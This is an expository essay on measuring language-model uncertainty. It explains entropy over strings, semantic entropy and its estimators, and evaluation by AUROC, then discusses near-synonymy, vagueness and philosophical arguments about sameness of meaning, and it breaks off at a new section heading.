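# Separating doubt about wording from doubt about content in language model confidence

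## Strings, sentences and propositions: what a model can be unsure of

A large language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them about medicine, law and history. Their answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong, so users want some indication of how far to rely on each one. Uncertainty estimation is the field that tries to provide it.

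A model's own probabilities are the obvious starting point for measuring its confidence, but they apply to pieces of text, while the user's question is about the world. Suppose a model gives half its probability to "France's capital is Paris" and half to "Paris is France's capital". *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that such a model is not uncertain in any sense that matters. It has doubt about wording, meaning that its probability is spread over different ways of saying the same thing. If the probability were split evenly between Paris and Rome, the model would have doubt about content, meaning a lack of confidence about which of several incompatible claims is true. The two kinds of doubt are easy to separate for capital cities, but harder when answers almost mean the same thing, when their boundaries are blurry, or when one answer gives more detail than another.

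### From the next token to a whole answer

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the German word "Trägheit" (inertia), which is three tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In the book's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the probability that the next token is "the" is 0.77.

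A string is a particular sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × p(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁, x)

Here x is the question or other prompt and s₁ to sₙ are the tokens of the answer. In the example, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

Length alone lowers an answer's probability. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has probability 0.12, even if the extra tokens only add courtesies. Some researchers correct for this by averaging the log probabilities of the tokens. Kuhn and colleagues say this correction has little theoretical justification and interpret it as assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is true for some tasks but not others.

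Nobody can list every string a model might produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of just ten tokens. Researchers therefore sample by asking the model the same question several times and collecting the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used ten answers per question for most of their experiments. An answer with probability 0.10 is missing from about 35% of batches that size.

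The spread of the sample also depends on temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to about 0.58. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers and more mistakes, and Kuhn and colleagues found that their uncertainty scores worked best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Part of the variety in a set of sampled answers therefore comes from the temperature the experimenter chose, and it would be odd to count that part as the model's doubt.

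### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

The standard number for how spread out a probability distribution is, is its entropy:

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

The sum is over all the strings. Entropy is zero when one string has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when n strings are equally probable. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if the logarithm is base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

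Kuhn and colleagues give an example with three answers to the question of what the capital of France is. "Paris" has probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94 nats. Now replace "Rome" with "It's Paris" and leave the numbers alone. The entropy is still 0.94, although the model now puts nine tenths of its probability on the right city. Only probabilities enter the formula, so what the strings mean can make no difference to the result. (Semantic entropy, the remedy that Kuhn and colleagues propose, adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same before applying the formula.)

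Calibration is one of two common ways to check an uncertainty score. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a measure that rewards calibration, is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This works well for multiple-choice tests. For free-text answers, however, the probability to check is that of the correct answer in any wording, so one would have to add up the probabilities of every possible wording, which Kuhn and colleagues call intractable.

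The alternative measures only how well the scores rank answers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. (*Semantic Uncertainty* swaps right and wrong in its definition, which must be a slip.) Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 1.7 and 0.6, and three right answers have 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The scores do not have to be probabilities, so AUROC can also be used to evaluate entropies.

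Entropy over strings predicts whether a model's answer is correct better than guessing does, but only weakly. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, a length-corrected version had an average AUROC of 0.691 over 30 combinations of model and task. A model with no idea of the answer will often spread its probability over many strings, but so will a model that knows the answer and has many ways to phrase it.

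An AUROC's reliability also depends on how answers are marked. In their main results, Kuhn and colleagues marked an answer right if it had an overlap score above 0.3 with a reference answer, based on the longest sequence of words that both contained in the same order, gaps allowed. This rule compares strings, so wording can affect the marking as well as the measure being tested, though they report similar results with other marking rules.

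### What a string says

*Propositions, sentences and statements* (Engel, 1998) defines a sentence as a string of words formed according to the syntactic rules of a language. The string "Thanks for of" is not a sentence, and strictly neither is "Paris". A proposition is what a sentence expresses on a given occasion, and it is true or false and can be believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* stresses that propositions are sharable, so two people can believe the same one even if they have no language in common.

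Sentences and propositions do not correspond one to one. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith looks out of the window in London and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, trusts yesterday's forecast and also believes that it is raining, but the sun is shining there. Both would use the same sentence, but Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they cannot believe the same proposition. Conversely, the two sentences about Paris express one proposition in different words. A string that is not a sentence can also express a proposition if the context fills in the rest, as "Paris" does when it follows a question about the capital of France.

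Entropy over strings can therefore overstate or understate a model's doubt about content. It is too high when many strings express one proposition, and it can be too low when one string could express several. For example, if a model always answers "at the bank" when asked where Jones spent the afternoon, the entropy is zero, even though the answer could mean a financial bank or a riverbank.

Credence is degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who wants to know how sure a model is of what it says is therefore asking for something like a credence, though whether language models have credences is disputed. Philosophers also disagree about when two sentences express the same proposition. For Gottlob Frege, a proposition was built out of ways of thinking about things, so "the evening star is bright" and "the morning star is bright" express two propositions, although both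 are about Venus. For the early Bertrand Russell, a proposition contained the things themselves, so the two sentences express one proposition if the two phrases simply stand for Venus. Any method for counting answers as "the same" relies on some position on this question, usually an unstated one.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, low detail and near-synonymy

In everyday speech, people call an answer "vague" or "ambiguous" when they learn nothing from it, which can happen for at least four different reasons.

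An ambiguous expression has several separate meanings. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011). Both meanings can be perfectly clear, and the speaker can usually resolve the ambiguity by saying which one they meant.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. For example, a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, no further investigation will settle whether he is tall. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which anyone can check by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which may remain unsettled after the count.

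Low detail is different from vagueness, because an answer can cover many possibilities and still have clear boundaries. If someone says Einstein was born in "1879", that leaves 365 possible days, but any given day is clearly either in that year or not. "In the late 1870s" is vague, since it is unclear whether 1876 counts. People confuse the two partly because "vague" in everyday English also means "not specific enough". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "prime number" as an example of a term that is general, because it applies to many things, but not vague. It also notes that the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true.

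Near-synonymy is a relation between expressions, whereas a single expression can be ambiguous, vague or low in detail. Near-synonyms share a core meaning but differ in detail, attitude or style. In *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, the computational linguists Edmonds and Hirst (2002) give the set "lie", "falsehood", "untruth", "fib" and "misrepresentation". All of these words refer to an untrue statement, but a lie is a deliberate attempt to deceive, an untruth may come from ignorance, and a fib is trivial, with "fib" itself a rather childish word. Edmonds and Hirst think that perfect synonyms, which could replace each other anywhere without changing the meaning or effect, are rare if they exist at all.

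One word can belong under several of these headings. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean somebody's offspring, of any age, or a young person. In the second sense it is also vague, since childhood does not end on an exact day, and in either sense it is unspecific, since it covers boys and girls. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) treat the word "harmful" similarly in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. It may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after we settle on emotional harm, it can be unclear whether a given remark qualifies.

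Ambiguity and vagueness affect confidence differently, which is enough reason to keep them apart when measuring it. Égré classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity because "tall" has many possible precise readings ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm" and so on), which differ from the two readings of "bat" mainly in being much closer together. He may well be right about the structure, but examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show the difference in confidence. Someone who is sure that all bachelors are men has no reason to become less sure on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal, whereas learning that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" does give someone who believes it is seaworthy a reason to be less sure.

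### Six answers about the weather

An example illustrates all of this. Someone asks a model what the weather was like in a town on a particular day, and the model has six possible answers. Their probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Probability p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| rainy | 0.30 | 0.361 |
| wet | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| drizzly | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| cold and rainy | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| chilly | 0.10 | 0.230 |
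| sunny | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.71 |

The entropy over strings is 1.71 nats, close to the 1.79 that six equally probable answers would give. By this measure, the model is about as undecided as if it were choosing evenly among five and a half answers. But most of the answers describe a grey, rainy day, so few readers of the list would think the model was that unsure.

It is harder to say exactly which of them agree. "Wet" and "rainy" seem nearly synonymous, but a day of sleet is also wet. "Drizzly" means lightly rainy, with no exact point at which drizzle becomes rain. "Cold and rainy" adds the temperature to "rainy". "Chilly" gives only the temperature, also has no exact boundary, and could be true together with any other answer on the list. Even "sunny", which differs most from the others, could describe a day with a shower after lunch. It is therefore unclear how much of the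 1.71 nats is doubt about the weather.

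## Semantic entropy: adding up probability by meaning

If "wet" and "rainy" are two ways of giving the same weather report, the obvious correction is to add their probabilities before measuring the spread. Semantic entropy does this for a whole set of answers. An earlier form of the problem appeared in multiple-choice tests, where synonyms that are not among the options can cause a model to miss the right answer.

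### Strings that compete for probability

A common way to test a language model on multiple-choice questions is to compute the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and take the most probable one as the model's choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) show in *Surface Form Competition* how this can go wrong. One of their questions is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. Because the probabilities of all strings add up to 1, the probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can end up as the most probable option.

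A correct answer loses the most probability when its phrasing is rare. When the question is which nation in North America is the most populous, OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing out how common each phrase is anyway:

score(y) = p(y | x) / p(y | x₀)

Here y is an option, x is the full question and x₀ is a short neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is rare after the lead-in, so the division raises its score. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the test with the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On ARC Easy, another set of science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many of the right answers there are stock phrases, so how common a phrase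 is helps predict whether it is right.

To check that competition was the cause, they reversed some questions. In the original version, the model has to continue "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the options come first ("It was 3 AM so") and the model scores the same ending each time, so the ending has no other string to compete with. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowers the log probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, which makes the answer roughly 55 times less likely if the logarithms are natural. In the reversed version, the log probability is about −12 either way. But reversal improved the accuracy of plain scoring for only four of the eight models, and for the largest it lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%, perhaps because the reversed sentences are less natural.

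*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition. It subtracts the probability of each option's own string from the total probability of all that option's synonyms, then sums the differences across options. It also gives a condition under which competition is harmless. Suppose the two leading options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and strings outside the list share 0.25. Even if all 0.25 belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the runner-up's total would be only 0.45, and it would still lose. When competition matters, the ideal prediction is the most probable set of synonyms rather than the most probable string.

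### Sorting sampled answers by meaning

Open questions have no list of options, so Kuhn and colleagues sample answers from the model and sort them into meaning classes, which are sets of answers they treat as meaning the same thing. A partition is a division of all possible answers into classes that do not overlap.

Kuhn and colleagues use entailment to decide which answers to group together. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It rained all day" entails "it rained", but not the other way round. If two answers entail each other, the researchers count them as having the same meaning.

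The comparison rule, which decides whether two answers agree, was at first a small language model called DeBERTa. It was trained on sentence pairs labeled "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and it assigns one of these labels to any new pair. The first sampled answer starts a class. The software compares each later answer with one member of every existing class, in both directions, and adds it to a class if the label is "entailment" both times. If no class fits, the answer starts a new one. Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer. Checking only one member per class is safe only if two answers that each mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other.

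The software attaches the question to both answers before comparing them, because "Paris" alone entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to the question. The question can also separate answers that would otherwise pass as equivalent. In a blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the question was which part of the body encephalitis inflames, and their system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" although only "brain" was correct.

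By 2024, Farquhar and colleagues had changed the comparison rule. For one-sentence answers, they asked GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, whether one answer entailed the other. For claims taken from biographies, they returned to DeBERTa but counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This looser rule groups "1879" with "March 1879", which mutual entailment would separate. Farquhar and colleagues chose between the rules partly by how well the resulting scores detected errors.

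### From classes to a single number

The probability of a meaning class c is the sum of the probabilities of its strings, and semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy formula applied to these sums:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all strings s in c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), over all classes c

In the earlier example with "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1, grouping the two Paris answers gives one class with probability 0.9 and another with 0.1. The semantic entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33 nats, down from 0.94 when each string is counted separately. If the second answer is "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", no answers are grouped and the semantic entropy stays at 0.94.

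Researchers have only a sample of the strings, so they have to estimate the entropy. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln p(c | x) over the classes they had found and described this estimate as unbiased, meaning right on average. But the formula as printed gives every class equal weight, so in the Paris example it yields (0.105 + 2.303) / 2, or 1.20 nats, rather than 0.33. The estimate would be unbiased if the average ran over sampled answers and the class probabilities were known, because common classes would then count more often.

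The 2024 version rescales the probabilities of the observed classes to add up to 1, then weights each class by its rescaled probability. Farquhar and colleagues write in their blog post that this change gave much better results.

That version also corrects for length by averaging the log probabilities of the tokens. The five-token and twenty-token answers from the earlier example then get the same weight, although the model produces the short one about five times as often. Because the weights are not the answers' actual probabilities under the model, the result is not strictly the entropy of the model's distribution over meanings.

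A simpler variant, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of sampled answers in each class instead of the answers' probabilities. If nine of ten sampled answers are in the Paris class, that class gets 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it for GPT-4, whose probabilities users could not access at the time, and found that it worked about as well as the weighted version. It also avoids the problem with length, since the model's sampling determines how often each answer appears. Many researchers now use it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) samples ten answers per question at temperature 1, groups them by mutual entailment with a DeBERTa-based model and takes the entropy of the counts. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) also uses counts, but groups answers by a similarity score.

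### Entropy over strings is wording plus meaning

The drop from 0.94 to 0.33 nats leaves 0.62 nats to account for, and these turn out to be exactly the doubt about wording. Let q(c) be the total probability of class c. A string s in that class has probability

p(s) = q(c) × p(s | c)

where p(s | c) is the chance of that wording, given that the answer falls in class c. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

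ln p(s) = ln q(c) + ln p(s | c)

Multiply both sides by −p(s) and add up over all strings. The left side becomes the entropy over strings. On the right, the ln q(c) terms collect into the entropy over classes, and the rest is the entropy of wording inside each class, weighted by how probable the class is:

H(strings) = H(classes) + Σ q(c) H(wording within c)

In the Paris example, the two wordings within the Paris class have probabilities 5/9 and 4/9, which gives an entropy of 0.687 nats. Weighted by the class's probability of 0.9, this is 0.618. The London class has only one wording, so it contributes nothing. Adding the semantic entropy gives 0.325 + 0.618 = 0.943, which matches the entropy over all three wordings.

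This is an instance of the chain rule for entropy. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same rule to split an answer's entropy by token position instead of by meaning. The entropy of the whole answer is then the sum of the average next-token entropies at all positions.

The identity holds exactly for any partition that puts every string in exactly one class, even an absurd partition that ignores meaning. It therefore does not prove that semantic entropy separates doubt about wording from doubt about content. The six weather answers, with the same probabilities as before, illustrate this.

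| How the answers are grouped | Entropy over classes | Average entropy within classes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 1.71 | 0 | 1.71 |
| "Rainy" with "wet", the rest alone | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.71 |
| "Rainy", "wet", "drizzly" and "cold and rainy" together, the rest alone | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.71 |
| By last letter | 0.50 | 1.21 | 1.71 |
| All together | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

(The second row adds up exactly before rounding.) Five of the answers end in "y" and one in "t", so sorting by last letter gives two classes with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their entropy is lower than the sensible grouping's in the row above, and the arithmetic is equally sound. A lower value is no reason to prefer a grouping, because merging two classes never raises the entropy over classes, and putting every answer into one class always reduces it to zero.

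The part of the entropy that the formula assigns to wording therefore reflects wording only if the partition correctly groups answers by meaning, and evidence that it does has to come from outside the formula. Researchers have mainly checked whether people group the answers in the same way and whether the resulting scores predict mistakes. A partition could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

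### How well the scores predict mistakes

When Kuhn and colleagues introduced their comparison rule, they checked it by hand-labelling 300 samples from each of two question sets according to whether the answers meant the same. DeBERTa's labels matched theirs on 92.7% of the samples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on 95.5% of those from CoQA, which asks about a given passage (an appendix has 95.3%). These are good figures for a first test, but short factual answers are an easy case. Ten answers to a CoQA question fell into only 1.27 classes on average when the model was right and 1.77 when it was wrong. If the labelled samples were typical, a rule that always returned "same" would also have had high accuracy. Even at 92.7% accuracy, about three of the 45 pairs among ten answers would have the wrong label. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, accuracy fell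 to 61% in a check of 100 comparisons.

Semantic entropy predicted the mistakes of a 30-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for length-corrected entropy over strings. On CoQA, the AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.75. Simply counting the meaning classes gave 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

Semantic entropy had a much larger advantage in 2024, when Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five question sets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic problems, and asked for full-sentence answers. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Full sentences can be worded in more ways, so grouping answers by meaning removes more variation, which probably explains part of the larger gap. But Farquhar and colleagues had also changed the estimator, the models and the comparison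 rule, and had fixed software bugs that made the earlier results worse.

Medicine provides a harder test, because the answers contain specialist terms and a small difference can matter. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) used 1,670 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, after excluding 154 that needed an image or table or did not suit short answers. GPT-4o answered each question ten times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.78), compared with 0.62 (0.60 to 0.65) for perplexity, a score that rises as the average log probability of an answer's tokens falls. On 105 questions for which specialist doctors judged the answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 (0.91 to 1.00) and perplexity 0.57. Better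 marking may explain some of the improvement in semantic entropy's score, and the small number of questions makes the higher figure less precise.

These results support semantic entropy as a warning signal, but they are weaker evidence that it works by grouping answers by meaning. In the obstetrics study, the grouping step succeeded for only 30% of the questions, though Penny-Dimri and colleagues found the scores informative even when grouping was incomplete. The more answers stay ungrouped, the closer semantic entropy is to entropy over strings, so some of its advantage over perplexity must come from asking each question ten times rather than from grouping. Perplexity is also a weak baseline. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, a study of medical licensing exams, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77 for one Llama model, while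 the probability of the response token had an AUROC of 0.84.

### Meanings that ten answers miss

Even with a perfect comparison rule, estimates of semantic entropy from small samples would be too low on average. In the Paris example, about 35% of batches of ten contain no "London", so their discrete semantic entropy is zero. The average over all possible batches is 0.27 nats, while the true value is 0.33. The shortfall grows when there are many rare meanings.

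Biologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, use the example of a butterfly collection from the early 1940s in which 118 species appeared once and 74 twice. The large number of species seen only once suggests that many more were still undiscovered. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this reasoning to meaning classes. Suppose five classes have probabilities in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The rarest then has a probability of about 0.09, so it appears less than once on average in ten answers.

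The standard correction, which goes back to the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of classes that appear only once. With n answers and f₁ such classes, the estimated coverage, meaning the share of the total probability that belongs to classes already seen, is

C = 1 − f₁ / n

Suppose ten answers fall into four classes of sizes 6, 2, 1 and 1. Two classes contain only one answer, so C is 0.8. Dividing the four observed classes by 0.8 gives an estimate of five classes in total. This treats a share of probability as a share of classes, which is right only if the classes are equally probable. The missing classes tend to be rare, so five is probably too low. The method gives no estimate when all ten answers fall into different classes, because C is then zero.

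Coverage can also correct the entropy itself. The Chao–Shen estimator, which comes from ecology, multiplies each observed frequency p by C to leave room for the unseen classes. It then divides each class's term by the chance that a class of that size would appear in the sample at all:

H = −Σ C p ln(C p) / (1 − (1 − C p)ⁿ)

For the four classes above, it raises the estimate from 1.09 to 1.42 nats. McCabe and colleagues use a modified version, in which C is the number of classes observed divided by an estimate of the total number of classes. That estimate is usually the larger of the Good–Turing figure and one based on graded entailment scores.

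McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators on five models and four question sets, comparing estimates from ten answers with semantic entropy computed from 100. Their estimator had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations. Plain counting did worst on biomedical questions put to a Mistral model, where its mean squared error was 2.04 and theirs was 0.73, equivalent to typical errors of about 1.4 and 0.85 nats. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which combines similar estimates in a different way, also finds that such corrections help most when the sample is smallest. Neither method can correct for answers that were grouped wrongly. McCabe and colleagues also grouped the 100 answers automatically, so a mistake in the comparison rule affects the benchmark as well as the estimate.

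They examined the grouping separately, using 131 questions that each have several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. On questions where this person found more than one meaning, the automatic grouping agreed with them on 85% of answer pairs when it used a DeBERTa-based rule and 84% when it used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On questions where the person put all 100 answers into one class, agreement was 89% and 80%, respectively. Every disagreement on those questions was a case where the automatic grouping split a single meaning, so it treated doubt about wording as doubt about content for 11% of pairs with the DeBERTa-based rule and 20% with GPT-4o-mini. Because only one person sorted the answers, we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed with each other.

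McCabe and colleagues also ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how well they detected wrong answers. Two estimates of the number of meaning classes were among the best. Semantic entropy, whether weighted or counted, ranked between seventh and eleventh, below ordinary entropy over strings, which was third or fourth. This conflicts with the earlier results, and the reason is unclear. The models and questions were different, and the comparison rule was applied to the answers without the question, which can matter a great deal when answers are short. Adding up probabilities by meaning evidently does not improve error detection in every set-up.

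### What semantic entropy takes for granted

Someone who reads semantic entropy as a measure of doubt about content relies on four assumptions.

1. **Sameness of meaning sorts answers into classes.** *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) makes this explicit by assuming that each output belongs to a single class. "Drizzly" would have to be either in the same class as "rainy" or in a different one, with nothing in between.

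2. **The classes are rival answers.** Doubt about content concerns incompatible claims, but the comparison rule puts two answers into different classes whenever they fail to entail each other. "Chilly" and "sunny" therefore count as alternatives, although a day can be both. A model that names Africa half the time and Asia the other half, when asked for any continent, gets a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats without being wrong or in doubt about anything.

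3. **There is one right level of detail.** When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The comparison rule separated them, and semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a likely error.

4. **Spread over classes is doubt about the facts.** A model that has picked up a common misconception may repeat it in all ten answers, in which case its semantic entropy is zero. McCabe and colleagues accordingly suggest that scores of this kind indicate how varied a model's meanings are, rather than whether its answers are accurate.

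## Near-synonyms and why sameness of meaning does not chain

Computing semantic entropy requires deciding whether pairs of answers, such as "drizzly" and "rainy", mean the same thing, and these decisions have to be consistent. If "wet" means the same as "rainy", and "rainy" means the same as "drizzly", then "wet" must mean the same as "drizzly". Otherwise, the three answers can't be sorted into separate classes. Mathematicians call a relation transitive if it carries over in this way. A relation divides things into non-overlapping classes exactly when it is transitive, symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and reflexive (everything matches itself).

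Exact sameness of meaning has all three properties. But very few words mean exactly the same, and "means nearly the same" is not transitive.

### Where the core of a meaning ends

Edmonds and Hirst began studying near-synonyms through work on machine translation. A program translating the French word "bévue" can choose among "error", "mistake", "blunder", "slip", "lapse" and several others. According to a dictionary they quote, "mistake" is less critical than "error", "blunder" is harsher than either, and "slip" suggests an accident. Probably none of them matches "bévue" exactly.

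They distinguish four kinds of difference between near-synonyms:

- **Denotation**, which covers what a word applies to, implies or emphasises. A forest is larger and wilder than a wood, with no exact dividing line. "Enemy" stresses antagonism, while "foe" stresses active warfare.
- **Style.** "Inebriated" is more formal than "drunk".
- **Attitude.** "Skinny" is unflattering, "slim" is a compliment and "thin" is neutral.
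- **Structure**, meaning which other words a word combines with. A task can be daunting, but people rarely speak of a daunting job. People pass away, but cattle only die.

Only differences in denotation can change whether an answer is true. The linguist D. A. Cruse distinguished two kinds of synonym by whether swapping them can change a sentence's truth. Replacing "violin" with "fiddle" cannot, whereas replacing "misty" with "foggy" may, even though the two sentences remain similar. The mutual entailment test used by Kuhn and colleagues makes the same distinction.

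Edmonds and Hirst object that Cruse's line depends on how finely we describe meanings. Any two words mean the same if the description is so coarse that it says only that each denotes a thing, while even "violin" and "fiddle" might differ in meaning under a fine enough description. They call this level of detail granularity, and they define the core of a word's meaning as the part that a description can capture above some chosen level. Their model attaches a whole set of near-synonyms to one coarse concept and records the differences between the words within the set. Dictionary makers already worked in a similar way, and one whom they cite wrote that synonyms can share a definition "up to a certain point".

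Whether two words mean the same therefore depends on where someone sets that point. The model partitions the words only once the point is set and each word belongs to exactly one coarse concept. Sameness of meaning is then transitive. If "wet" shares a concept with "rainy", and "rainy" shares it with "drizzly", then all three share it.

Edmonds and Hirst suggest that a concept is a good candidate for a core if several languages have words for it. But languages divide things up differently. The German "Wald" covers forests and some of what English speakers call woods, while "Gehölz" covers smaller woods and copses. A translator could go from "forest" to "Wald" to "woods" to "Gehölz" to "copse", with each step reasonable in some situation, even though a copse is only a small clump of trees. Edmonds and Hirst put all five words in one group. This makes sense for a program that then chooses the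 best word from the group, but it would be a mistake when measuring confidence, because a model whose answers varied between "forest" and "copse" would seem to have no doubt about content.

### The case against exact synonyms

Edmonds and Hirst allow for a few exact synonyms, mainly in dialects and technical vocabulary, such as "groundhog" and "woodchuck". The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1949 that there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out his argument, which starts from an expression's extension, the set of things it applies to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" have the same extension, because neither applies to anything, yet they differ in meaning. Goodman noticed that compounds built from them do have different extensions, since "picture of a unicorn" and "picture of a centaur" apply to different pictures. He proposed that two terms have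 the same meaning only if they have the same extension and so do all the matching compounds built from them.

No two terms pass this test. For example, the phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description but not an unmarried-man-description, so the compounds "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" have different extensions. The same construction works for any two expressions. Goodman accepted this result and concluded that likeness of meaning comes in degrees. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ only in such contrived compounds, so they are closer in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur".

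One can object that "bachelor-description" seems to sort phrases by the words they contain. If so, it is no surprise that different words give different results. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson later defended a related distinction, between truths of meaning and truths of fact, by arguing that people grasp it before they have any theory of it. Goodman had already written in a 1947 letter that he had no such grasp. Edmonds and Hirst complain that philosophers who argue against exact synonymy also dismiss the weaker kinds, perhaps unintentionally. This is a little unfair to Goodman, who concluded that words can be more or less alike in meaning.

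Under Goodman's strict test, every string a language model could produce would be its own meaning class, so doubt about wording would be zero by definition.

In 1950, Benson Mates raised a different puzzle, about "lawyer" and "attorney". Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy. Replacing the last "lawyers" with "attorneys" gives "Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy". If even one philosopher doubts that the first belief guarantees the second, this new sentence is false, and replacing a word with its synonym has made a true sentence false.

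The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* describes several replies. Hilary Putnam gave up the principle that synonyms are always interchangeable and looked for a subtler one. Alonzo Church kept the principle. His argument, adapted to this example, imagines a language with a single word for both "lawyer" and "attorney". In that language the two sentences are identical, so one cannot be true and the other false. Church concluded that the doubters must really be doubting something about words, that is, whether "lawyer" applies to everyone "attorney" applies to. Tyler Burge objected that this doubt leads back to a doubt about attorneys themselves, since "attorney" applies to someone if and only if that person is an attorney. The supplement answers that only people who know what "attorney" means can take this step, but concedes that Church never explained how someone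 who understands English could have the doubt about words.

Mates's puzzle arises in sentences about what people believe or doubt, so it affects few of the questions people ask a chatbot. Goodman's argument is more general, but researchers could ignore it too if near-sameness of meaning were enough to sort answers into classes.

### Boiling, hot, warm

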